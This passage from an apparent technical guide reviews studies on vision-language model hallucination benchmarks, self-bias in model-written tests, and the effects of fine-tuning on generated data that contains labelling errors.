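- **Valid items.** Have people check a random sample and count the items with a clear question and a correct key.
- **Agreement with people.** Have people look for hallucinations in the models' answers and correlate their results with the benchmark's scores.

A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Yan and colleagues used 20 versions of nine VLMs:

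| Benchmark | Task | Repeated test | Reworded test | Valid items | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Yes or no | 1.00 | 0.36 | 84% | 0.96 |
| AMBER, questions | Yes or no | 1.00 | 0.36 | 90% | 0.93 |
| AMBER, captions | Captions | 0.94 | 0.53 | 74% | 0.88 |
| OpenCHAIR | Captions | 0.99 | 0.55 | 76% | 0.68 |
| MMHal | Free text | 0.88 | 0.88 | 79% | 0.75 |
| GAVIE | Free text | 0.91 | 0.91 | 88% | 0.79 |

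POPE's scores were almost perfectly repeatable, although 16% of the sampled questions were invalid. That share is close to the one in *RePOPE*, which found wrong or ambiguous answer keys for an average of 14.6% of the questions.

The yes-or-no tests did badly when Yan and colleagues reversed the questions so that the correct answer changed from "yes" to "no". Qwen-VL-7B's accuracy on POPE fell from 79.1% to 50.0% because it answered "no" to almost everything in the reversed version. In the caption tests, changing the instruction from "Describe the image" to "Provide a description of the image" made some models write about 10 words instead of 100, and shorter captions contain fewer hallucinations. The models are from about 2023, and newer ones probably handle negated questions better, so the low correlations may not apply to them. A developer can repeat the test on current models by rewording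 the questions.

Scores on free-text tests changed less under rewording but agreed less with human judgments. In MMHal and GAVIE, GPT-4o graded how badly each answer hallucinated, but its grades were inconsistent. Yan and colleagues built a benchmark, HQH, in which a language model wrote questions from existing image annotations and people removed the faulty ones. The judge first decides whether the main answer matches the key and then counts any other false claims. HQH reached 1.00 on the repeated test, 0.99 on the reworded test and 0.96 for agreement with people. Yan and colleagues also chose the measures, so some of this success is to be expected, but comparing an answer with a key is probably easier for a judge than choosing a grade.

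POPE's correlation of 0.96 with people's judgements is compatible with the large changes of rank in RePOPE because the models in RePOPE had much closer scores. Four of the models that Yan and colleagues tested ranged from 54.8% to 79.1% on POPE, and wrong answer keys rarely reverse gaps that large. The 17 models in RePOPE were all within 4.4 points of each other by F1. A high correlation across a wide range of models is weak evidence for the order of the best ones, so a developer choosing between two close competitors should check how well a benchmark agrees with people on models of similar ability.

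## Testing whether a benchmark favours the model that wrote it

A VLM can have an advantage on a benchmark it wrote. If it miscounted the legs of a five-legged chair and recorded "four" as the correct answer, it will probably miscount them again on the test and earn a point that a more accurate model loses. It may also word questions in a way that suits it, or ask mostly about things it perceives well, such as furniture rather than handwriting. If the same model grades free-text answers, it may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own.

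Only the wrong answer key is an error in the data, and a person can find it by checking every item against its image. A test made up entirely of sound questions about furniture would pass the same check and still favour the model that wrote it. A biased judge is a fault in the scoring, and the developer can replace the judge without changing any items.

### How Silencer measures self-bias

A model may do well on its own test simply because the test is easy. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, a study of text benchmarks, therefore divide each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same test. They call the result its relative performance, and define self-bias as

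self-bias = relative performance on the model's own test − relative performance on a human-made test

Suppose a model scores 84% on its own test, where the reference models average 70%, and 66% on a human-made test, where they average 60%. Its relative performance is 1.20 on the first test and 1.10 on the second, so its self-bias is 0.10, or 7 percentage points on its own test.

Seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each wrote a mathematics test and a language understanding test, and all seven took every test. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

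The human-made tests, MATH and MMLU-Pro, are an imperfect baseline. Models wrote some of the options in MMLU-Pro, and several of the seven models may have memorised questions from both tests. A statistical check found signs of memorisation for two models in mathematics and four in language understanding. Memorising raises a model's score on the human-made test, which makes its self-bias look smaller than it is and the other models' self-bias look larger.

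### How much of the bias comes from wrong keys

Yuan and colleagues then changed one part of the benchmark at a time. They tested the wording by having each model reword the human-made questions. They tested the choice of questions by having each model write new ones, which OpenAI's o3-mini reworded and answered in place of people. They tested the answer keys by using each model's own answers to the human-made questions.

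| What came from the tested model | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Answer keys | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Whole benchmark | 0.103 | 0.058 |

They attribute 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding to wrong answer keys. These are shares of the sum of the three effects, which in both subjects is larger than the bias of the whole benchmark, so the effects must overlap. The models may also have made more mistakes on the human-made questions than on their own, which would exaggerate the effect of the keys. Even so, the keys mattered far more than the wording or the choice of questions.

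A short proof in the paper explains why a model's own keys help it. If model i gives answer y with probability pᵢ(y), it matches a key it wrote itself with probability Σ pᵢ(y)² and a key from model j with probability Σ pᵢ(y)pⱼ(y). Averaged over all the models, the first probability is never smaller than the second, because their difference is a sum of squares, (pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y))².

For the chair, suppose model A answers "four" 90% of the time and "five" 10%, while model B answers "four" 20% of the time and "five" 80%. Model A matches its own answer key 82% of the time and model B matches its own 68%, but each matches the other's key only 26% of the time. This calculation doesn't use the correct answer. The proof covers only the average, and a model that often switches between two answers can match a more consistent model's keys more often than its own.

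### Mixing several generators

To reduce this bias, Silencer uses several generators to write the same benchmark. They pool their lists of topics, reword one another's questions, and re-evaluate each answer key using the other models' answers. Silencer then combines their tests, taking more questions from generators whose results agree with those of the combined test.

| Version of the benchmark | Mathematics: self-bias | Mathematics: correlation with human-made test | Language: self-bias | Language: correlation with human-made test |
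|---|---|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.121 | 0.79 | 0.080 | 0.68 |
| With the changes to topics, wording and keys | 0.100 | 0.84 | 0.052 | 0.71 |
| Several generators, mixed equally | 0.022 | 0.92 | 0.008 | 0.80 |
| Several generators, weighted | 0.014 | 0.94 | 0.001 | 0.83 |

Across three tasks and two ways of generating questions, self-bias fell from an average of 0.113 to about 0.01, and the correlation with human-made tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The whole procedure used about 30% more tokens. Most of the improvement came from mixing the tests. The bias of an equal mixture stayed at 0.021 even when the tests had four times as many questions.

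A benchmark with almost no self-bias can still contain many wrong answer keys. o3-mini graded 87.7% of the keys as correct before the changes and 89.2% afterwards, so by its grading more than a tenth were still wrong. Mixing questions from several generators spreads the benefit of the wrong keys among them, but a model from another developer that wrote none of the questions may benefit less. If all the generators make the same mistake when counting the chair's legs, they will agree on the wrong key.

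### Separating the test writer from the judge

When the answers are free text, the judge can add its own bias. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured this bias separately from the bias introduced by the model that wrote the test, using machine translation, also a text task. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of several languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, and all three models translated every text into English.

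Xu and colleagues scored the translations with MetricX-QE, an independent program, to isolate the effect of writing the test. They isolated the effect of judging by having the models grade translations of texts that people had written. In a third set-up, one model both wrote the test and judged the translations. They turned the scores into ranks, with 1 as the best, then took the rank each model gave itself and subtracted the average rank the other two models gave it. A negative number means that a model favours itself.

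| What the model did | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the test | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Judged the answers | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

All three models produced more bias when they both wrote the test and acted as judge than when they only wrote the test. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two effects compound. For Gemini and GPT, however, judging alone produced more bias than doing both. The judging test used different texts, so the results in the separate rows can't simply be added.

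When one model did both jobs, its own translations always ranked first, so at most one of the three benchmarks can have identified the best model. The models' average ranks were between 1.12 and 1.22 on their own benchmarks and between 1.46 and 1.78 on the others. The three models are close in quality, so a moderate bias was enough to decide their order. All three benchmarks ranked three weaker open models in the same order.

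The test-writing effect seems to come partly from repetition. A model that is weak in a language reuses a few patterns of its own, which it may then translate better than its competitors. In the most extreme case, 22% of Gemini's texts repeated the same short phrases over and over. The models also wrote easier texts when they had to supply a translation at the same time. A VLM that writes a question and its answer together may likewise avoid anything in the image that it can't recognize.

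Using more varied texts reduced the bias only a little. From each model's 200 texts, Xu and colleagues picked the 50 that were least alike. Using these instead of a random 50 changed the test-writing bias from −0.21 to −0.17 for Gemini, from −0.24 to −0.20 for GPT, and from −0.05 to slightly above zero for Claude. When the models also judged the answers, GPT's bias did not improve.

On chatbot questions in English, Gemini and Claude showed almost no bias, but GPT still had a bias of −0.21. Most visual benchmarks are in English, so repetitive language may matter less for them. However, a VLM could have a similar weakness in tasks it does badly, such as counting.

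### What is known about visual questions

No study seems to have measured self-bias on questions that VLMs wrote from images, with the wrong keys still in place. *ProMQA* (2024), a set of questions about cooking videos, comes closest. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote questions, both models answered both sets, and people graded the answers:

| Model that answered | GPT-4o's questions | Gemini's questions |
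|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.8 | 36.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.0 | 12.7 |

GPT-4o and Gemini each did worse on their own questions than on the other's. Neither favoured itself as a judge, since GPT-4o led by 5.9 points when it graded the answers and by 6.9 when Gemini did. But the models wrote the questions from text descriptions of the cooking steps, without the video, and a person checked the questions and answers. That check removes most of the wrong answer keys, which were the main cause of bias in Silencer.

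Zhang and colleagues also compared generators for AutoConverter. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote wrong answer options for visual questions, and the resulting rankings of VLMs had an average correlation of 0.90. They concluded that the choice of generator added no significant bias. The answer keys came from existing datasets, though, so this experiment could not detect the effect of wrong keys either. Bao and colleagues chose each question writer at random from three VLMs to limit self-bias, but they compared only the spread of the models' scores and did not check whether each model did better on its own questions.

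A model that checks the questions may gain an advantage too. In *LiveXiv*, Shabtay, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write questions about figures and tables in scientific papers, and kept only those for which Claude agreed with the answer key. The check reduced the share of wrong keys by 38.5% and removed 6.15% of the good questions. Claude then came first on the benchmark, while GPT-4o did surprisingly badly. Claude may have been the best model, but Shabtay and colleagues warn that removing the questions on which it disagreed with the key may have helped it.

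### A crossed test for VLMs

A developer could measure self-bias directly by giving the same images to several VLMs from different companies and having each write a test. These VLMs, and some models that had written no test, would then take every test. With multiple-choice questions, no judge is needed. People would also answer the questions without seeing the answer keys, to find out which keys are wrong.

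Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) already use most of this design in *BenchBench*. In most of their nine sets of tests, six models write the questions and ten answer them. Some sets are based on visual benchmarks in medicine and mathematics. For each model, they take its average score on tests written by its own company's models and subtract its average on tests written by other companies' models. This difference also grows if the company's models write easy tests, so it needs to be compared with other models' scores, as in Silencer. They report that the effect varies from one set to another. They also remove questions with suspected wrong answer keys before scoring, so a study of wrong keys would have to score the removed questions as well.

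The result can depend on how the developer handles wrong keys. Suppose two equally good models each write 1,000 questions, 100 of them with wrong keys. On the 900 questions with correct keys, the model that wrote the set gets 774 right and the other model gets 756. On the remaining 100, the writer matches the wrong key 60 times and gives the correct answer 30 times, while the other model matches the wrong key 20 times and gives the correct answer 60 times.

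| Treatment of the 100 questions | Writer's score | Other model's score | Writer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the wrong keys | 83.4% | 77.6% | +5.8 points |
| Delete the questions | 86.0% | 84.0% | +2.0 points |
| Correct the keys | 80.4% | 81.6% | −1.2 points |

If the developer deletes the questions with wrong answer keys, the test loses many that the model that wrote it can't answer, and the remaining questions slightly favour that model. If the developer corrects the keys instead, those questions stay in the test and lower that model's score, so it is worth publishing results for the original, shortened and corrected tests. For free-text answers, the developer can measure the judge's effect by repeating the scoring with judges from different companies.

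Consider a benchmark in which 5% of the answer keys are wrong. If the model that wrote it matches those wrong keys 40 percentage points more often than an equally accurate competitor, the score formula gives that model a 2-point advantage (0.05 × 40).

### Writing the test by hand

Another way to avoid self-bias is to have people write the items. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, argue for this in tests of hallucination detectors, programs that look for false statements in a VLM's answers. They say that a test whose false statements come from particular models inherits those models' traits and becomes less useful as newer models replace them. A detector may also do well on such a test only because it has learned one model's habits.

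Mickus and colleagues' dataset, SHEEP, has 18,400 answers from five VLMs and 1,600 that people wrote with deliberate mistakes, such as a wrong count or a misread sign. People wrote 400 of these directly, and the rest are corrected machine translations. Annotators agreed more often about where the mistakes were in the human-written answers than in the VLMs' answers. Mickus and colleagues also tested how well ten VLMs detected mistakes in four languages. Results on the human-written answers correlated with results on each VLM's answers at 0.71 to 0.92, so the human-written answers seem to be a reasonable substitute.

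The clearest sign of inherited traits came from a detector built on LLaVA-NeXT. When Mickus and colleagues adjusted its threshold using LLaVA-NeXT's own answers, its F1 fell by about 0.01, whereas using answers from people or any of the other four VLMs raised it by 0.04 to 0.08. This supports keeping the detector and the source of the test data separate, but data generated by another model worked about as well as human-written data. They did not follow a benchmark over several generations of models, so they did not measure how quickly such tests age.

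Human-written mistakes may be easier to recognise than real hallucinations, because Gemma 3 classified them more accurately than it classified any VLM's answers in three of the four languages. The study concerns detectors, so its results may not apply to tests in which a VLM answers questions.

### The case for generating tests anyway

Developers who generate tests can reply that ageing is easier to fix when a new test costs little. In *Zero-shot Benchmarking*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) spent about $5 on a 500-question English text test, which they compare with more than $100,000 for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions written by experts. When better models appear, a developer can use them to generate the test again.

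They also made a visual test, for which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 prompts about photographs and graded the answers. The test ranked 85% of pairs of VLMs in the same order as people's votes, compared with 82% for the average of a group of standard benchmarks. The 12 VLMs form only 66 pairs, so the difference is two pairs. Good overall agreement also doesn't rule out an advantage for Claude. Xu and colleagues adapted their prompts from this project and still found self-bias.

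Pombal and colleagues suggest using several judges, and Silencer's results support using several generators. Neither replaces checking the answer keys. A blind check of 400 questions would take 67 hours of work. At the €15 an hour that SHEEP's annotators earned, that would cost about €1,000, which is still far less than GPQA cost.

A developer can also combine the two approaches by generating most of the questions with several models and having people write a few hundred more about the same kinds of images. The human-written questions provide the baseline that Silencer's definition requires. If a generator's relative performance is clearly higher on the generated questions than on the human-written ones, the developer can exclude the questions that model wrote and compare it with other models on the rest.

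## Fine-tuning on generated data that contains errors

Fine-tuning a model on a wrong answer makes it more likely to repeat that answer. The harm depends largely on whether other examples in the dataset contradict the answer.

### What one wrong answer does

During fine-tuning, the model gives every possible next word a probability. For each word v, the training program then moves the model's internal score for that word in proportion to

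t(v) − p(v)

where p(v) is the model's probability for the word and t(v) is 1 for the next word of the stored answer and 0 for all others. Suppose a model looks at the chair with five legs and gives "five" a probability of 70%, "four" 20% and "six" 10%:

| Word | Probability | Push if the stored answer is "four" | Push if the stored answer is "five" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 0.70 | −0.70 | +0.30 |
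| Four | 0.20 | +0.80 | −0.20 |
| Six | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Training on the wrong answer changes the model's weights more than training on the right one, "five", would, because the model already considered "five" likely. But a single update is small, and updates from other pictures of chairs counteract it.

Suppose the training set has 100 pictures of five-legged chairs, with "five" as the stored answer for 80 and "four" for the other 20. If nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two groups, the training updates toward "five" and "four" balance when the model gives "five" a probability of 80%. "Five" is then its most likely answer for every picture, so it can answer correctly for all 100 chairs even though 20 of the stored answers were wrong.

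But suppose the generator wrote "four" whenever the fifth leg was in shadow. The 20 wrong answers then correlate with a visible feature of the images, so the model fits the data best by learning the generator's mistake, answering "four" for chairs with a leg in shadow and "five" for the rest.

### Random and systematic errors at the same rate

Fujimura, Dohi and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLM Pseudo-Labels Train a Time-Series QA Model That Outperforms the VLM?*, compared the two kinds of error directly. They used 10,000 curves in ten shapes, such as a straight rise, a bell curve and a cubic curve. A program had drawn the curves, so the correct labels were known. GPT-4o looked at plots of the curves and chose a shape for each. Fujimura and colleagues then trained a smaller model on 9,000 of these labels. It received the numbers behind each curve instead of the plot. They also trained it on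 correct labels and on labels with random errors:

| Source of the training labels | Labels that were correct | Accuracy of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 100% | 99.9% |
| Program, with random errors added | 80% | 99.5% |
| GPT-4o | 81.7% | 93.1% |
| Program, with random errors added | 40% | 47.2% |

GPT-4o scored 80.2% on the same test, almost 13 points lower than the model trained on its output. Even so, GPT-4o's errors lowered the trained model's accuracy by 6.8 points, about fifteen times as much as a similar number of random errors did.

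GPT-4o's labels for cubic curves explain part of the difference. It called some of these curves concave, convex or bell-shaped, but it labelled most similar curves correctly, and the trained model repeated few of these mistakes. GPT-4o also labelled most of the cubic curves in one group with similar features "sigmoid" (S-shaped). The trained model did the same, although these curves look different from real sigmoids.

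The last row of the table shows that random errors don't always cancel. With 40% of the labels correct and the errors spread over nine other shapes, the right label was six times as common as any wrong one. Yet the model averaged only 47.2%, and its results varied widely between runs. It had to learn what the shapes look like from the same noisy labels and often failed to do so.

Ten clean curves are much easier to tell apart than the contents of a photograph, and 90 correct labels were enough to reach 81.8%. The difference between random and systematic errors should matter more for photographs, because VLMs make many of their mistakes on particular tasks, such as counting.

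### Details that the model can't see

Liu and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated much less in its descriptions when they raised the resolution of the images from 336 to 448 pixels a side, although the training answers still contained the same errors. They used this result to question the usual explanation in 2023, which was that models learned to hallucinate from hallucinated training data. They suggested that a model can tolerate a few errors, but learns to hallucinate if many of its training answers mention details too small for it to see.

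A true caption can have the same effect in training as a false one if it describes details the model can't see. For example, a caption may correctly give the number on a car's licence plate, but the model receives a shrunken copy of the photograph in which the plate is a grey smudge. Training still makes the model more likely to produce that number. Since the model can't read the plate, it can only learn that descriptions of cars include a licence number, and it may then invent one for the next car.

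Liu and colleagues do not report how much hallucination in descriptions fell. On POPE, the larger model's F1 rose by only 0.2 to 0.5 points at the higher resolution, so their evidence for the idea is weak.

Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Visual Gap*, tested it more directly by removing details that a model couldn't perceive from its training captions. A language model turned each caption into questions, and the VLM answered each question several times. If more than 20% of its answers to a question were wrong, Gemini removed or blurred that detail in the caption. In one caption, "three limousines" became "vehicles". They then fine-tuned LLaVA-7B on the original or the adapted captions, and people judged its descriptions of new photographs:

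| Training captions | False claims in the model's descriptions | Reference details that the descriptions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 33.4% | 48.1% |
| Written by people, adapted | 17.1% | 31.8% |
| Written by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.3% | 65.3% |
| Written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, adapted | 15.8% | 47.4% |

The adapted captions led to fewer false claims but less complete descriptions. Shorter text explains only part of the gain, because cutting sentences from the captions gave a worse balance between accuracy and detail. The human-written captions probably contained fewer errors than Gemini's, yet LLaVA-7B made more false claims after training on them. This fits the idea that unseen details do harm even when they are true. Who wrote the captions made little difference for the other two models in the study. The judgements cover only 20 photographs per model.

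This makes the HalluciDoctor result harder to interpret. Its corrections to LLaVA's data made MiniGPT-4 hallucinate less. Some of the phrases it deleted were false, but others may have been true details that small VLMs couldn't detect, and deleting either kind could have reduced hallucination.

### Whether the damage lasts

Gou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted but Not Broken*, argue that wrong training answers do serious but shallow damage. They took 100,000 items from LLaVA-1.5's training data and had GPT-4o replace the correct answers to 60% of them with wrong ones. They then trained a model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and averaged its scores on 11 benchmarks:

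| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| 100,000 correct items | 61.7 |
| 40,000 correct items | 59.3 |
| 40,000 correct and 60,000 wrong items | 39.1 |
| The same mixture, with 1.4% of the model's parameters switched off after training | 57.1 |

Removing 60,000 correct items lowered the score by 2.4 points, while replacing them with items that had wrong answers lowered it by 22.6. Developers with plenty of data are therefore usually better off leaving out any part they doubt.

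The last row supports the claim that the damage is shallow. Gou and colleagues restored most of the lost score by switching off parameters that strongly influenced the wrong answers but not the correct ones. The harm was also mostly limited to the kinds of task that had wrong answers. When they corrupted everything except the short-answer questions, the model did about as well on short-answer tests as one trained on correct data.

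A developer must already know which answers are wrong to find the right parameters. Further training on correct data is more practical, and 20,000 items were enough for a clear improvement. The damaged model could help select correct items. In an experiment where 50% of the answers were wrong, Gou and colleagues asked the model whether each stored answer was correct, then trained it further on the answers it rated most likely to be correct. Its average score rose from 49.1 to 60.2. This selection did not work with a language model of only 0.5 billion parameters.

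GPT-4o had been told to give wrong answers, which may make these errors unusually easy to undo. In one example, it changed the number of giraffes from three to two, which a model that can count three giraffes can recognise as a mistake. If a generator miscounts the legs of a chair without being told to give a wrong answer, the model being trained may miscount them too and accept the answer.

### Evian: choosing 10,000 items from 300,000

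Jia and colleagues also injected errors to test whether a filter could avoid them. They had a text-only Qwen3 model rewrite 250,000 answers from existing visual datasets so that each contained a subtle error, such as a wrong colour, an invented object, a hasty conclusion or a false fact. They did not change another 50,000 answers, which an earlier filter had selected for quality.

Once their method, Evian, has split an answer into description, inferences and factual claims, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gives it three scores from 1 to 5:

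- **Image-text consistency:** whether the image supports the description.
- **Logical coherence:** whether the inferences follow from what is visible.
- **Factual accuracy:** whether the claims about the world are true.

Jia and colleagues averaged the three scores, kept the 10,000 best items and used them to fine-tune Qwen2-VL-2B, a small VLM. They compared the result with models trained on other selections:

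| Training data | Items | Average over six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All data, with injected errors | 300,000 | 63.77 |
| Random selection | 10,000 | 63.18 |
| Best by a single overall score from Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10,000 | 66.34 |
| Best match between image and text, according to BLIP-2 | 10,000 | 68.13 |
| Best by Evian's three scores | 10,000 | 70.20 |
| All data, before the errors were injected | 300,000 | 70.07 |

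They take this as evidence that a small, clean dataset can beat a much larger one. But in the last row, a model trained on all of the original data, including its natural errors, did practically as well as the one trained on Evian's selection. This suggests that most of the gap between 63.77 and 70.20 comes from the injected errors. Reaching about the same average with a thirtieth of the data still saves a lot of computing, although the larger dataset gave better results on four of the six benchmarks.

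The selected set has identical scores in both comparisons, so it appears to be the same set, selected from the data with injected errors. If so, the experiment does not show how well Evian selects from data with only natural errors, which may be harder to detect. A text-only model generated the injected errors by following a list of 14 types. A VLM's own errors, however, tend to involve things that are hard for VLMs to perceive, so a judge such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B may misperceive them too.

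Evian's scores also measure more than errors. An answer with no inferences gets 2 for logical coherence, and one with no factual claims gets 2 for factual accuracy. A flawless description of a street therefore averages only 3, while an answer that also explains and adds facts can reach 5. Part of the benefit of selecting by these scores may come from training on answers with more explanation and facts. When Jia and colleagues left out the logical coherence score, training on the selected items gave an average of 57.27, worse than training on a random selection.

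### Training with and without verification

Qi and Wang studied errors that arose naturally, though not from a VLM. Their program used human annotations of photographs to generate 2.5 million pairs of yes-or-no questions. The questions in each pair differ in one detail, such as whether the picture contains exactly one toilet or exactly six, and have opposite answers.

They wanted to improve Qwen3-VL-8B by training it on pairs it appeared to get wrong. As with any difficulty filter, this also selected pairs with wrong labels. They checked 100 apparent failures by hand and found 45 real mistakes by the model, 37 wrong labels and 18 ambiguous pairs.

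To remove the bad pairs, Qi and Wang used three judges from different developers: Claude Sonnet 5, Seed2.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each judge answered every question from the image without seeing the stored label, and a pair stayed in the dataset only if the majority agreed with both labels. The judges kept about a third of the 45,430 failures they checked. Of the 100 that a person had examined, they kept 30 of the 45 real mistakes, 4 of the 18 ambiguous pairs and 1 of the 37 with wrong labels. Qi and Wang had used those 100 pairs to set up the check, so the check probably does somewhat worse on new ones. In a later sample of 200 training answers that had passed, 5% were false.

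They then trained the model on 12,000 verified pairs and, separately, on 12,000 unverified ones. Both training sets also included 12,000 general examples, mostly with the model's own earlier answers, to help preserve its other abilities. For the test, one of them labelled 747 new pairs from the images alone, without seeing the stored labels. These pairs were a sample of all the generated questions, not just the model's failures. A model had to answer both questions correctly to get credit:

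| Kind of question | Before training | After unverified training | After verified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and other attributes | 88.0% | 81.6% | 90.3% |
| Counting | 98.0% | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| Negation | 88.7% | 37.8% | 79.7% |
| Whether an object is present | 95.9% | 90.0% | 96.6% |
| Position | 66.7% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| All | 87.4% | 80.8% | 92.4% |

Training on unverified data made the model worse overall, but it improved performance on questions about position almost as much as training on verified data did. This was despite wrong labels in 8 of the 20 position failures in the hand check. Perhaps errors in opposite directions, such as "above" for "below" and the reverse, cancelled out. Without the negation questions, the model's average would have risen from about 87% to 92%.

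### A shortcut that other benchmarks missed

The questions about negation include "Is there no toaster to the left of a knife?" If the toaster is there, the answer is no. After training on unverified data, the model answered such questions mostly from their wording. When the object was absent, it got 4.0% of the pairs right, down from 88.0% before training. It did slightly better on held-out negation questions with a black image than with the photograph.

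The verified data encouraged the same habit. Of its 2,400 negation pairs, 2,254 were about objects in the picture, so the answer to "Is there no ...?" was nearly always "no". The verified model's accuracy on absent objects fell from 88.0% to 65.9%. A dataset whose labels are all correct can still teach a false rule if it contains too few counterexamples.

Qi and Wang also tracked the models' progress on established benchmarks, including MMBench, NaturalBench, HallusionBench and RePOPE. On each of these four, the model trained on unverified data scored within 0.7 points of the one trained on verified data, so a developer who relied on these benchmarks would have seen no reason to verify the data.

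Verification did not prevent several other losses:

- **Two images:** When the model had to choose which of two pictures matched a caption, its accuracy fell from 74.3% to 49.6%. It fell just as far after training on the general examples alone, so the question pairs were not the cause. The model had stopped describing the pictures before choosing.
- **Objects under other objects:** On a separate set of photographs, the model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions about an object underneath another fell from 84.5% to 26.4%. It could still pick the right caption for these photographs.
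- **BLINK:** On this test of visual perception, the score fell by 3.3 points, mostly on tasks with two images.

A developer may not need to collect failures. When Qi and Wang trained the model on verified pairs drawn at random, it scored 92.0% on the same 747 pairs, within a point of the model trained on verified failures. The judges kept 72.5% of the random pairs, more than twice the share they kept of the failures, so fewer pairs had to be judged for each one kept. The study covers one VLM and questions written from templates, and one person labelled the whole test.

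### How a student learns its teacher's mistakes

Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, on the output of a larger one, the teacher. The student can learn from the teacher's finished answers, and a wrong answer then has the same effect as any other false target. It can also learn from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer, and the training program compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's at each word.

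*Verifying Visual Claims Step by Step for On-Policy Distillation* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows how on-policy distillation passes on a teacher's visual mistakes. Training pushes the student toward or away from a word by the teacher's probability for that word minus the student's. Suppose the people in a photograph are wearing formal suits, but the teacher mistakes these for casual clothes. The student has written "People are dressed", and the teacher gives "casually" a probability of 80% as the next word, while the student gives it 30%. The push is +0.50, and training keeps raising the student's probability until it also reaches 80%. The calculation doesn't check the image, so a student that was right about the suits learns to describe them as casual.

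Li and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter teacher and a 2-billion-parameter student. GPT-6-Luna looked for steps in the teacher's reasoning that contradicted the image and corrected the false part. GPT-6.1-Sol checked each correction, which left 2,530 pairs of wrong and corrected steps. During distillation, an extra term in the training objective rewarded the student for giving the corrected words a higher probability than the wrong ones.

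They then tested the student on new questions for which the teacher was known to have made a visual mistake:

| Student's response | Ordinary distillation | With verified corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the teacher's mistake | 7.2% | 3.6% |
| Is wrong in another way | 41.9% | 43.7% |
| Is correct | 50.9% | 52.7% |

The corrections halved the rate at which the student repeated the teacher's mistakes, but only half of the avoided mistakes were replaced by correct answers. A program identified the repeated mistakes by matching words, so it could miss a mistake that the student phrased differently. Some matches would probably have occurred without distillation, since the two models belong to the same family and may misread the same pictures.

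The corrections raised the average score on four visual mathematics benchmarks from 33.6% to 40.5%. Some of this gain may come from the knowledge of the GPT-6 models, which are much stronger than the teacher. Better answers don't guarantee better perception. Another method, which gave more weight to words that depend on the image, raised the mathematics average to 36.9%, but the share of reasoning steps that contradicted the image also rose, from 19.1% to 22.9%.

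### When the test comes from the same generator

If one generator writes both the training data and the test, a model can learn the generator's mistakes and earn points for them. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, 100 of them with wrong keys, and the training data contains the same kinds of mistake. Training leaves the model's results on the 900 sound items unchanged, but teaches it to repeat many of the generator's errors on the other 100:

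| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sound items answered correctly | 720 | 720 |
| Wrong keys matched | 20 | 80 |
| Items with wrong keys answered correctly | 60 | 15 |
| Measured score | 74.0% | 80.0% |
| True accuracy | 78.0% | 73.5% |

The developer sees a gain of 6 points, but the model has become 4.5 points less accurate. Testing on new images would not reveal the drop, because the generator makes the same kinds of mistakes on them.

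Models can also learn such errors from labels made by people, as EVA-02 seems to have done with ImageNet's. Fujimura and colleagues avoided rewarding learned errors by testing against the correct labels. If they had also used GPT-4o's labels for the test, a perfect model would have scored only 80.2%, and classifying cubic curves as sigmoids would have raised a model's score.

Generated pictures may add to the overlap, because developers also train image generators on captions written by VLMs. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?*, found that 17% to 20% of the objects named in such captions were not in the pictures.

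Training and test questions can share misleading patterns even when the labels are correct. Qi and Wang tested the models on 1,500 new failures that the three judges had verified, as well as on their 747 independently labelled pairs. The original model got 10.0% of the new failures right. After training on unverified data, it got 76.0% of them right, although its accuracy on the independently labelled pairs had fallen. A simple program that read the questions without the images got 73.2% of the new failures right.

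Relabelling the test by hand does not remove these patterns. The question generator used the singular only when asking about exactly one object. Answering "yes" to every singular question and "no" to every plural one solves 78.7% of the counting pairs among the new failures, and 91.3% of those that a person had labelled independently.

Rewording the questions is another useful check. When Qi and Wang paraphrased the independently labelled questions about position, the verified model's accuracy fell from 96.8% to 87.3%. The original model scored 62.0% on the paraphrased version, so most of the improvement was real. The safest test has questions from another source and answers from people who looked at the images. The test can be fairly small, but developers should expect to label more items than they will use. Qi and Wang labelled 1,276 pairs to get 747, mostly because the image did not settle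 the answer for many of the rest.
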